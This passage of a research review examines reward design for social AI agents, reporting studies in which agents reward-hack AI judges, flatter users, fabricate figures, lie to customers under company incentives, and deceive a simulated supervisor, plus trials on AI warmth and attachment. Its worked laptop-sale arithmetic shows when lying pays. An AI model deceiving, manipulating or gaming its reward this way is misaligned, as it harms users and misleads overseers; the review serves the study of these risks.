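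This discrepancy is a warning sign of reward hacking, but not proof. Some of it may be chance, because the human averages come from only 28 conversations per method, while the judge's averages match those from the full test of the harder scenarios. *Sotopia-RL* also reports that the correlation between human and AI scores was highest for the final method, at 0.87. But a correlation shows only whether the two rank conversations similarly, so it would still be perfect if a judge gave every conversation two points too many.

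*Sotopia-RL* argues against reward hacking by testing whether its gains hold with a different judge, partner or evaluator. With each of five AI judges, Sotopia-RL beat goal-only training by 0.56 to 0.90 points. It also won with all five partner models, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet its lead was only 0.10 and the average over all seven scales fell. On separate safety tests, the agent was less likely than the imitation model to continue toxic text and answered moral questions about equally well.

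These checks make it unlikely that the agent was exploiting a quirk of GPT-4o. They do not rule out a weakness shared by all five judges, each of which reported a gain at least six times as large as the one human raters reported. The trained agent's messages were about twice as long as the imitation model's (77 words versus 37). *Sotopia-RL* treats this as a sign of richer conversation, but the same result could occur if AI judges prefer long messages.

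None of the tests measures whether the agent manipulated its partner. In one published conversation, the trained agent persuades a fellow camper to share the only blanket on a cold night, acknowledging how good the warmth feels and promising to stay close to the fire. These remarks would be considerate if the agent meant them, but a judge reading the transcript would probably give the same score if it did not. *Sotopia-RL* acknowledges that current tests may miss manipulation and deception. Evaluators could test for this by telling the partner the agent's private goal afterwards, then asking whether it would still agree and still feel closer to the agent. The reported human ratings cover only goal completion, so they do not show whether people agreed that relationships had improved.

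### Rewarding rapport first and results later

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SocialRL* that training on one message at a time does not account for how an early remark affects the rest of a conversation, so their method trains on whole conversations. A second network estimates how much reward is still to come, which lets a friendly opening earn credit for an agreement ten messages later. With their discount factor of 0.95, a reward ten turns away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

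Every message also gets its own reward, based on six qualities. For each quality, a language model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria that suit the moment, and the score is the share of criteria the message passes. In a negotiation, one criterion might be whether the agent made a concrete offer. The table describes the six qualities and shows what happened when the researchers removed each one from the reward. Each time, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it with GPT-5.5 as the other person. Relationship change runs from −1 to 1.

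| Quality removed | What it rewards | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Goal advancement | Moving towards the agent's own goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Strategic positioning | Choosing a suitable tactic, such as holding firm or conceding | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Relational attunement | Tact, warmth and respect for the other person's feelings | 61.8% | 0.401 |
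| Persona consistency | Staying in character | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Contextual coherence | Following naturally from what came before | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| Turn quality | Being concise and neither stalling nor closing too early | 63.1% | 0.481 |
| Model before training | | 52.5% | 0.458 |

Without relational attunement, the agent achieved far more goals than the untrained model but had worse relationships. The other five qualities were therefore not enough to protect the relationship as the agent learned to achieve its goals. The full reward, which included relational attunement, gave the best results for both goals and relationships. The researchers repeated each evaluation five times, but this does not measure how much the results would vary if they trained the agent again.

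The weights on the six qualities change during a conversation. Early messages earn more for coherence, staying in character and rapport, middle ones for advancing the goal, and late ones for closing the conversation while preserving the relationship. A language model identifies the stage of the conversation and sets the weights. This method worked better than a fixed timetable, in which relational attunement fell from 30% of the score to 20% and then 10%, while goal advancement rose from 10% to 30%. With the fixed timetable, agents achieved 60.4% of goals and a relationship change of 0.487.

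Building rapport before pursuing results makes sense in a difficult conversation between colleagues. Salespeople do the same, and so do people who commit romance fraud, which Kirk and colleagues compare to social reward hacking. The six qualities would not distinguish these cases, because none of them covers whether what the agent tells the other person is true or whether its concern would last beyond the agreement.

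The formula may also encourage agents to prolong conversations. Each message earns up to 0.3 for the six qualities, and the last one also earns a reward for success. Suppose success is worth 1, and an agent that could finish now first sends one more message, which passes 80% of its criteria. Discounting reduces the value of success by 0.05, but the extra message adds about 0.23. The turn-quality criteria discourage needless stalling, but they make up only part of the score. Developers could check whether agents learn to exploit this by tracking how long conversations continue after an agreement is within reach.

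### What the SocialRL audit checked

Wang and colleagues had three people check the automatic scores for 100 conversations. The correlation between human and AI ratings was 0.816 for individual messages, 0.930 for goal achievement and 0.946 for relationship change. This is stronger evidence on relationships than *Sotopia-RL* offers, because these raters scored the relationship as well as the goal.

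However, the raters and the judge answered the same limited question. The judge was instructed to assess how far the other character's favourable view of the agent had changed, using signs such as warmth, trust and willingness to cooperate. A successful deception would raise all three. Their close agreement therefore shows that the judge can recognise when a character appears to like the agent more, but not whether the character has good reason to.

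The relationship score can also depend on the test. The researchers retrained Sotopia-RL and compared it with the untrained model on 259 new scenarios, using their own judge. Goal achievement rose from 42.3% to 48.6%, but relationship change fell from 0.311 to 0.260, even though relationship was one of the three rewards. Relationship change rose on two of three other sets of scenarios and fell slightly on the third. A competitor's reimplementation may not match the original, but these results suggest that a gain on one relationship scale does not reliably carry over to another.

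A goal score can undervalue good behaviour, as one published example shows. The agent plays Ethan, who has to speed up a board game because his friend Benjamin takes too long over each turn. The untrained agent is so accommodating that Benjamin notices the problem himself and proposes a one-minute limit. It scores 0 because Ethan neither raised the problem nor suggested a solution. The trained agent turns Benjamin's passing mention of a timer into a firm agreement and scores 1. Both get a relationship score of 0.6. The difference in goal scores follows from how the scenario defines Ethan's goal, but a counselling agent with a similar reward would get no reward when clients solved their own problems.

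### A simulated user's feelings as the reward

In SOTOPIA, each agent pursues a goal of its own. A companion or counsellor is supposed to help the user, so developers may prefer to reward how the user feels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, do this with a simulated user that has a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user reasons about how the message made it feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation ends when the user reaches its emotional goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is:

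reward = final emotion score / 100

The researchers call these emotion rewards "verifiable" because the score follows from explicit reasoning about the user's character and situation, so a developer can inspect why it changed. This is weaker than verifying the answer to an arithmetic problem, because nobody can verify that a real person would feel the same. Using only the final score also means judging the conversation by the standards the user holds at the end. Carroll and colleagues showed that this ignores any earlier objections.

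Training a 7-billion-parameter model on this reward raised its average score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a very low emotion score fell from 76% to 9%. The model largely kept its general abilities, with only slight drops in its scores for mathematics and following instructions.

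DeepSeek-V3 plays the same kind of simulated user in the benchmark as in training. The test scenarios were new, but any error in how DeepSeek-V3 simulates what comforts people would raise scores in both training and testing. Performance also depended on the simulated user's character. The best agent's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 with a more demanding and reserved user, which accepted 33% of the agent's strategies instead of 52%.

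Wang and colleagues also tried training on the demanding user from the start, but the resulting agent scored worse with both demanding users (44.7) and ordinary ones (66.4). They suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. This explanation is reasonable, but it leaves developers with a trade-off, because an easily pleased user speeds up learning but may also reward replies that a more sceptical person would reject.

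During training, the agent came to use much more praise and deep empathy, but it still rarely gave advice or analyzed the user's problem. Advice lowered the emotion score at the start of training and raised it by the end. The researchers interpret the change as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That may be right for someone who wants to be heard, but someone with an eviction notice may need practical advice even if it does not immediately make them feel better.

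The training scenarios include a more direct conflict between feeling better and being helped. In 66 of the 500, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the agent to agree. Agreeing is the obvious way to raise the emotion score, whether or not the user was at fault. In other scenarios, the user wants help reflecting on what happened. An agent that can tell these users apart will score highest by challenging only those who want to be challenged. This resembles what Williams and colleagues found with gameable users, although here the developers wrote the users' wishes into the scenarios.

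### A companion trained on empathy and human-likeness

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, criticise this kind of simulation because the same model plays the user and scores the conversation. They trained a 32-billion-parameter companion with two separate reward models and added their scores. The first gives a reply one point if it sounds as if a person wrote it, and the second gives one point if it is more empathetic than a reference reply of middling quality. Otherwise, each gives zero.

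The empathy model first infers what the user is like and what they need from the recent conversation, then judges whether the reply fits. The researchers do not rely on what users say they prefer, because someone who normally likes enthusiasm may want calm, practical help when under stress. To check the model's inferences, the researchers showed the analysis of each training conversation to the person who had originally labelled it. This is a useful safeguard, but the finished companion has no such person to correct it if it wrongly decides that a user doesn't mean what they say.

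The human-likeness reward led to some of the clearest reward hacking in this area. The researchers first used leading language models to judge whether a person had written the text. During training, the reward kept rising while the companion produced increasingly strange text that the judge labeled as human. On a later test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the source correctly only 42–51% of the time, about as well as guessing. On examples from the training where the reward hacking occurred, their accuracy was 12.5–32%.

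Zhang and colleagues then trained two judges of their own. One saw only the reply, and the other also saw the preceding conversation.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on hacked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

When the researchers trained the companion with the first judge, which looks like the best choice in this table, the companion learned to write replies that sounded natural whether or not they made sense. They considered only the second judge usable for training, despite its poor score on the hacked examples. Those examples came from an earlier form of cheating, so a good score on them did not show that a judge could resist the next one.

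The empathy judge was 93% accurate on replies like those in its training data but 69% accurate when another language model, Kimi K2, had written the replies. Training a companion pushes it towards replies unlike those in the judge's training data, so the lower figure probably better predicts the judge's accuracy later in the companion's training.

Echo-N1 beat the model it started from in about 80% of AI-judged comparisons. But the project also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write reference replies for training and to judge its tests of emotional intelligence, so a preference peculiar to Gemini could influence both the training and the test results. Even with better judges, the human-likeness reward could make a companion more pleasant to talk to while making it easier for users to forget that it is not a person.

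### Checking quality outside the reward

The over-optimisation curve predicts that a counselling agent trained on a reward model alone would improve at first and then get worse, while its reward kept rising. Zhang and colleagues saw a related decline while training their empathy judge. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the reward soon levelled off, and the judge's accuracy on separate test examples then fell. Accuracy kept improving when they also scored the quality of the judge's reasoning.

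For a counselling agent, the working alliance could serve as the outside measure, since it should be harder to raise through warmth alone. A developer who saw only the reward might keep training after the counselling had started to get worse.

Developers could also add penalties that change during training, because a fixed penalty covers only the faults its designer expected. For example, if a counselling agent starts praising everything a client says, developers might add a penalty that outweighs the reward for doing so. The agent may then learn to repeat the client's words in a sympathetic tone, which would require another penalty.

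Such penalties can still address only the faults that something detects. Excessive praise is visible in a transcript, but no conversation may show that a client who feels understood every week has stopped confiding in their partner, especially if the simulated client has no partner and no life between sessions. If the same kind of language model supplies both the reward and the penalties, both may miss the same faults. An evolving penalty could also teach an agent to hide a behaviour in a form that the detector doesn't recognise. This happened in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, where the agent still talked users out of their trips after false confirmations were filtered out.

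### When simulated users want different things from people

All of these methods assume that a simulated user responds to an agent roughly as a person would. For social agents, a mismatch would matter a great deal in sycophancy and in relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a closer personal bond, such as an agent saying that it missed the user.

Suppose people rate a plain greeting at 7 and "I missed you" at 6, while simulated users rate them at 6 and 7. A reward based on the simulated ratings would favor "I missed you", even though people prefer the plain greeting.

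| Greeting | Rating by people | Rating by simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greeting | 7 | 6 |
| "I missed you" | 6 | 7 |

A reward model trained on the simulated ratings will score the second greeting higher, and the agent will learn to use it. Generating a million more conversations would make the estimate of the simulated users' preference more precise, but no closer to what people prefer. If the developer also tests the agent on simulated users, the change will look like an improvement. Simulated users that gave low ratings to any sign of attachment would instead produce an agent that is colder than people want and might be a poor companion for someone who is grieving.

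A simulated user can match people's average preference and still miss how individuals differ. If half of a group like relationship-seeking and half dislike it, a simulated user that is indifferent to it will give the correct average. An agent trained on that simulated user gets no reward for finding out which kind of person it is talking to. The developer could write different personalities, as in RLVER, but would then be deciding how common each preference is and how it shows in conversation.

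A developer can correct some of these errors at modest cost by using real users, who are not needed for every training conversation. Before training starts, a few hundred people could each talk to two versions of an agent and rate them, and the developer could compare their preferences with those of the simulated users. The developer would need to repeat the comparison as training changes the agent, because simulated users that respond realistically to ordinary replies may not do so for the unusual replies that earn the highest scores. Even then, people and simulated users might agree because both rate flattery highly, so the developer would still need to check the ratings against what happens in people's lives outside the conversation.

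## Rewards for completing social goals

A developer can avoid some of the errors of AI judges by rewarding an agent for a result that anyone can check, such as a completed sale, a signed agreement or a smoker who passes a breath test. But a sales record doesn't show what the agent told the customer. The result depends on another person's choice, so the agent can get it by offering something they want or by misleading them, and it earns the same reward either way. Training also favours building rapport only where it helps the agent get the result.

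### Whose goal the agent serves

The risk of manipulation depends partly on whose goal the agent is completing. Someone who asks for help quitting smoking has chosen that goal. The agent might still shame or frighten them into it, but they can at least tell whether they have quit.

The goal may belong to the operator, the company that deploys the agent, rather than to the user. If the operator wants subscriptions renewed, the agent earns its reward by overcoming users' doubts about renewing. Many products mix the two kinds of goal, such as a weight-loss coach that helps users lose weight but also sells them the operator's supplements.

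An agent can also deal with another party on its user's behalf, for example by negotiating a tenant's rent with a landlord. The reward leaves out the landlord's goals. The tenant may be delighted with a deal that the agent got by lying, so the tenant's ratings would not reveal the lie.

### Sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what language models learn when they compete for an audience. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: turning a product description into a sales pitch, a candidate's biography into a campaign speech, and a news article into a social media post. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, who read two versions of each text and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

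The researchers compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, including the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. Neither method scores whether a text is true. The table shows the results for text feedback. A 50% win rate against the untrained model would mean no improvement.

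| Task | Model | Contests won | Share of texts with a problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures: 5.7% to 7.2%; populist language: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures: 5.1% to 6.4%; populist language: 23.0% to 25.0% |
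| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% to 1.4% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

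Most of the problems became more common after training, but the increases did not closely track gains in success. Qwen's pitches won almost no extra sales and still misrepresented products more often, while Llama's posts won more likes with fewer unsupported figures. Some of the changes are very small. The number of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented products rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, and three runs of the same check on the trained model gave counts between 10 and 15. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation from Qwen.

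The disinformation check flags a text only if it contains a number that is missing from the source. It therefore flags correct figures from elsewhere and misses false claims without numbers. The simulated audience is another weakness, because its members never receive the product and the seller loses nothing by making a false claim. The example personas also include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the personas' biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populist language again increased on average, but unsupported figures in campaign speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

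The trained Llama model's product descriptions were also more persuasive to people, winning 56.2% of 925 comparisons in a test with 38 participants, close to the simulated result. But the participants did not receive the products either, so the test could not show how buyers react when a claim turns out to be false.

### Training on changed minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, all with real people. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots told to persuade them, and rated their agreement with political statements before and after the conversation.

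The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. During new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive. As an alternative, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows the effects on two Llama models.

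| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of the far larger GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained less, about 0.6 points on average.

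Accuracy seems to fall because the chatbots make more claims, not because they discover that lies persuade. Chatbots were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more attitude change. When the researchers told the larger Llama to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A reward for changing minds does nothing to prevent false claims. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

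Sales and donations require action, and the tactics that prompt action may differ from those that change attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. People who felt they had learned more changed their attitudes more, but there was no such link with signing. An agent rewarded for signatures might therefore rely less on facts than one rewarded for changing minds, and the two rewards might affect accuracy differently. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people who talked to an AI system gave away 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to professional canvassers.

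### When the truth gets in the way of the goal

An agent that knows the truth but withholds or contradicts it to reach its goal is more worrying than one that makes false claims by accident. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AI-LieDar*, built an early test of this behavior on the SOTOPIA role-playing environment. They gave six models of the time goals such as selling a product with a hidden defect, and each was fully truthful in less than half of its conversations. The test counted evasion and omission as partial lies. Its prompts also spelled out a motive for lying and told the agent that the other person did not know the truth, so the results show how those models behaved when strongly encouraged to lie.

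A newer paper, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), distinguishes lying from ignorance. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a customer-service agent first answers a neutral question, such as whether a certain customer is entitled to a refund. Only agents that answer correctly go on to the scored conversation, where a private note describes the company's interest in refusing. The customer is a simulated user that can look up the policy.

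Of the 18 models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half of the cases. Without the company's incentive, no model with reported results lied in more than 2.1% of cases. The conflict of interest therefore made some models lie much more often, although the note in the refund cases included a request that the agent avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation", which comes close to permission to lie.

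The same researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results of these conversations. Lying barely changed, from 51% before training to 52%, when they rewarded the result the company wanted, and fell to 40% when they rewarded the result the customer was owed. This is limited evidence against the idea that any operator's goal will teach an agent to lie. The model already lied often, and only 10% of its practice conversations ended as the company wanted, so it had few successes to learn from.

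### Negotiators trained on profit

Training on profit had a clearer effect in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026). In the simulation, a buyer and a seller exchange messages and offers over goods such as rice or soap. Each has a private limit, the highest price the buyer should pay or the lowest the seller should accept. The reward is the trained agent's share of the gap between the two limits, or zero if there is no deal.

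Before training, agents that knew both sides' price limits often misled the other side but still got the worse deal. Training an agent on its own profit moved prices strongly in its favour, and an AI judge that could see both limits rated it less honest. On a scale from 0 to 4, honesty fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers would have done better to walk away. A single model trained to play both sides closed fewer deals than before training, and the two sides together earned less.

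Lying and bargaining skill are separate. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents allowed to deceive lied more but did not win more often. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and captured more than twice as much of the available gain as larger models. The agent was rewarded for a verified economic result, which would be the same whether or not its persuasion was honest.

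### Adding a relationship score

An obvious remedy is to reward the relationship as well as the goal, as Sotopia-RL and SocialRL do. Whether this would restrain a dishonest negotiator depends on what the other person knows when the relationship is scored.

In this invented example, an agent sells a used laptop for an owner who would accept £150. The laptop would be worth £300 to the buyer with a good battery, but only £180 with its failing one, and only the agent knows the battery is failing. The sale price is halfway between £150 and what the buyer believes the laptop is worth, so it is £165 if the agent is honest and £225 if it lies. The agent earns one point for every £10 of profit, plus a relationship score from −5 to 5.

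| | Honest sale | Blunt lie | Friendly lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £165 | £225 | £225 |
| Goal score | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Relationship score on the day | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total on the day** | **4.5** | **7.5** | **10.5** |
| Buyer's real gain or loss | +£15 | −£45 | −£45 |
| Relationship score after discovery | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| **Total after discovery** | **4.5** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

On the day of the sale, the relationship score rewards the agent for being friendly but not for being honest. Giving it more weight would not help, because the honest sale and the friendly lie both score 3. The two separate only when the buyer finds out. Suppose the developer waits to see whether that happens, the chance of discovery is p, and the relationship score has weight w. The lie gains 6 points of profit and loses 8 relationship points if discovered, so honesty earns more on average only if

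8 × w × p > 6

With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the relationship would need more than three times the weight of the goal.

A relationship score can still discourage behaviour the other person notices, such as threats, insults or constant pressure. But if the score penalises open pressure and misses hidden deception, training favours an agent that keeps people content while exploiting them. Neither Sotopia-RL nor SocialRL scored honesty, so the strength of this effect in practice is unknown.

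Measuring the result later could help. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained an agent to ask for donations and included changes of mind in its reward. Fewer simulated donors backed out after agreeing. Fewer changes of mind are a better sign than agreement alone, but an agent can reduce them by helping people reach decisions they will stand by or by making it embarrassing to back out.

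### When the same people meet again

An agent that lies to a repeat customer risks losing future sales. Suppose the laptop buyer would return for more purchases, each worth £15 in honest profit, but would leave after discovering a lie. Lying about the battery brings in an extra £60 now. If discovery is certain, the lie is profitable only when fewer than four purchases remain. If the chance of discovery is one in four, it is profitable when fewer than 16 remain. The prospect of future sales therefore protects the buyer best early in a long relationship and less as the end approaches, provided that the training reward includes those sales.

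A long relationship also builds trust, which makes a lie more likely to work. KnownLieBench carries the customer's trust from one case to the next. The 11 models that lied most told lies about equally often to trusting and suspicious customers, but 58% of the lies to trusting customers succeeded, compared with 18% of those to suspicious ones. An agent that plans far enough ahead could therefore gain most by being honest in small matters and lying in a large one.

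These figures depend on a formula for trust that the researchers chose. If a customer's trust starts at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, it drops to about 0.37 when the customer catches a lie, and the agent then needs ten honest disclosures in a row to restore it. A lie that the customer does not catch raises trust by 0.01, almost as much as an uneventful honest exchange. Real customers may forgive a lie more easily than the formula assumes, or they may never return.

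Guilt also restrains human negotiators. In *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?*, Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray found across four studies that people who got away with a lie felt guilty, were less satisfied with the negotiation, and were less likely to choose the same counterpart again, even though lying helped them get better deals. A reward based on profit has no equivalent of guilt unless the developer adds one.

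Short tests can miss how deception develops over time. *LH-Deception* (2025) tested 11 models on long sequences of connected tasks under a simulated supervisor. Some models that had seemed honest in short tests deceived the supervisor, often in escalating steps. The supervisor's trust fell even when the work still looked good, so a developer who scored only completed tasks would have missed the decline.

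*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) extended SOTOPIA to pairs of characters who meet in 40 episodes and remember earlier ones. With the full history in memory, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 became less believable and completed fewer goals as the episodes went on. Short summaries largely fixed this for GPT-4o and Gemini. But every model's goal completion fell again in five harder scenarios that required knowledge of past meetings, while human players' goal completion stayed the same. These are older models, so the result is weak evidence of how well current agents use their memory.

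The summaries recorded negotiation techniques that had worked and the other character's likes, dislikes and habits. Much of this information could help an agent be considerate, but it could also help the agent manipulate the other character. Goel and Zhu scored only goal completion and believability, leaving out SOTOPIA's relationship scale. In some of their scenarios, one character repeatedly asks the other to donate to charity, which becomes harder once the other has already given. An agent that got a donation every time would earn excellent scores, even if its friend had come to dread their meetings.

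## What trials with people show about engagement, attachment and well-being

To find out whether engagement, approval and attachment coincide with what is good for someone, researchers have to follow real people for weeks. Ideally, they also randomly assign each person a kind of agent, but few studies have done both.

The most informative study so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which consists of two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. Kirk also led the work on socioaffective alignment, which called for studies like this one that follow relationships over time.

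### Setting the dose of warmth

Both trials vary how relationship-seeking an agent is. A more relationship-seeking agent uses more human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and gradually discloses more. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector rather than a prompt, because participants can override a prompt by asking the chatbot to behave more like a tool.

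A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer. In simplified form:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, v, on pairs of replies, so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding ones more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at five doses, λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. When simulated users tried to get the model to change its style, strongly steered versions shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while prompted versions shifted by about 4.

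In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with one version of the agent for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates, and to use an agent with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

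### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but not always. For example, a long-term smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy much.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the agent was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly people agreed each week that they felt sad that week's conversations were over. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. All measures run from 0 to 100.

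| Measure | Average lead of warm agents | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, faster with warmer agents |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, faster with warmer agents |
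| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured before and after |

Only about half of the drop in the warm agents' lead came from people tiring of them. The warm agents' engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session, while the cold agents' rose by 0.19. At first, people therefore overrated the warm agents and underrated the cold ones by about the same amount.

Kirk and colleagues note that excitement also declines in good marriages while attachment deepens, so they do not consider its decline worrying in itself. They are concerned that people felt less understood as they became more attached. However, separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the agent. Some of the rise may be ordinary sadness at an ending rather than a craving that had built up since the first week.

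The researchers also looked for attachment in people's behavior. After the last session, they told participants that the servers were shutting down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. 44% did, even though pay was fixed and the goodbye took up their own time. These people reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately (65.6 versus 35.9), which suggests that the questionnaire answers reflected real feelings. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after the last session as after a single session.

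This is better evidence that people became attached to the agents than that warmth caused the attachment. On average, warm and cold agents did not differ significantly in how many people said goodbye to them, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Almost 16% of the group using that version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% in the other groups.

Liking fell while wanting rose for 23% of participants, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm agent instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm agent instead of politics with a cold one. But they classified people only by the direction of their trends. Someone whose enjoyment dipped slightly and who felt a bit sad in the last week would count, so the 23%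 is not a rate of addiction.

### Why the warmest agent did not win

People liked moderately warm agents best. Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve with a positive term for λ and negative terms for λ² and λ³, so the rating rises with warmth at low positive doses and falls at higher ones. Engagement, attachment, seeing the agent as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at a dose of about 0.5. The trial used only five doses, so the true peaks could be at somewhat higher or lower doses.

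Training on users' ratings could still increase attachment, even though users seem to resist an agent that is too friendly. It would push the agent towards the moderate dose of relationship-seeking that people rate most highly, which is also roughly where they become most attached. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, so a further increase would have moved it closer to the most highly rated dose.

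People could easily tell whether their agent remembered them, but memory had no effect on how much they liked it and no detectable effect on their health. Warmth partly gave the same impression as memory, since even people without the memory feature rated warm agents 13 points higher for personalisation. Four weeks may be too short for a shared history to become something people would hate to lose.

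### Mood improved, but health did not

Before and after the four weeks, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connections. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

Warmth had no detectable effect on either. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 (less than one point on an IQ scale), so the trial rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. Warm agents slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also shrank with repetition.

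Discussing their feelings for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have been harmful, because compared with people who had only a single session, the emotional group did about the same and the politics group did better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations take up time that could have gone to something more useful. That interpretation relies on comparing people across trials, to which they were not randomly assigned.

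The health result compares warm agents with cold ones. It doesn't show whether talking to an AI system is better than not talking to one, because everyone in the main trial talked to one every weekday. The participants were a cross-section of British adults who were paid to have short conversations on set topics. Someone who chooses to talk to an AI companion late at night after a divorce may respond quite differently.

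### Rewards based on first impressions

Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, when warmth has its greatest advantage. Suppose a developer is choosing between a plain agent and a warm one that makes more mistakes, and deducts 6 points from the warm agent for those mistakes. The warm agent wins by 5 points (11 − 6) with ratings from the first session, but loses by 2 (4 − 6) with ratings from the twentieth.

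Waiting a month would correct this error, but the warm agent would still look better if the developer measured how much people wanted to continue, because that had increased even as they liked the agent less. A retention reward has the same weakness. The warm agents scored better on both the early measure and the later measure of wanting, although users' emotional health was the same with either kind of agent. A longer horizon therefore helps only if the developer measures something that reflects benefit to users.

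Helpfulness ratings favoured neither kind of agent, so they would have avoided the bias in this case. Kirk and colleagues did not train their agents on any of these ratings. Participants rated fixed versions of the agents, so the trials show how far the proxies diverged from well-being before optimisation. Goodhart's law gives reason to expect a larger gap once an agent is trained on them.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

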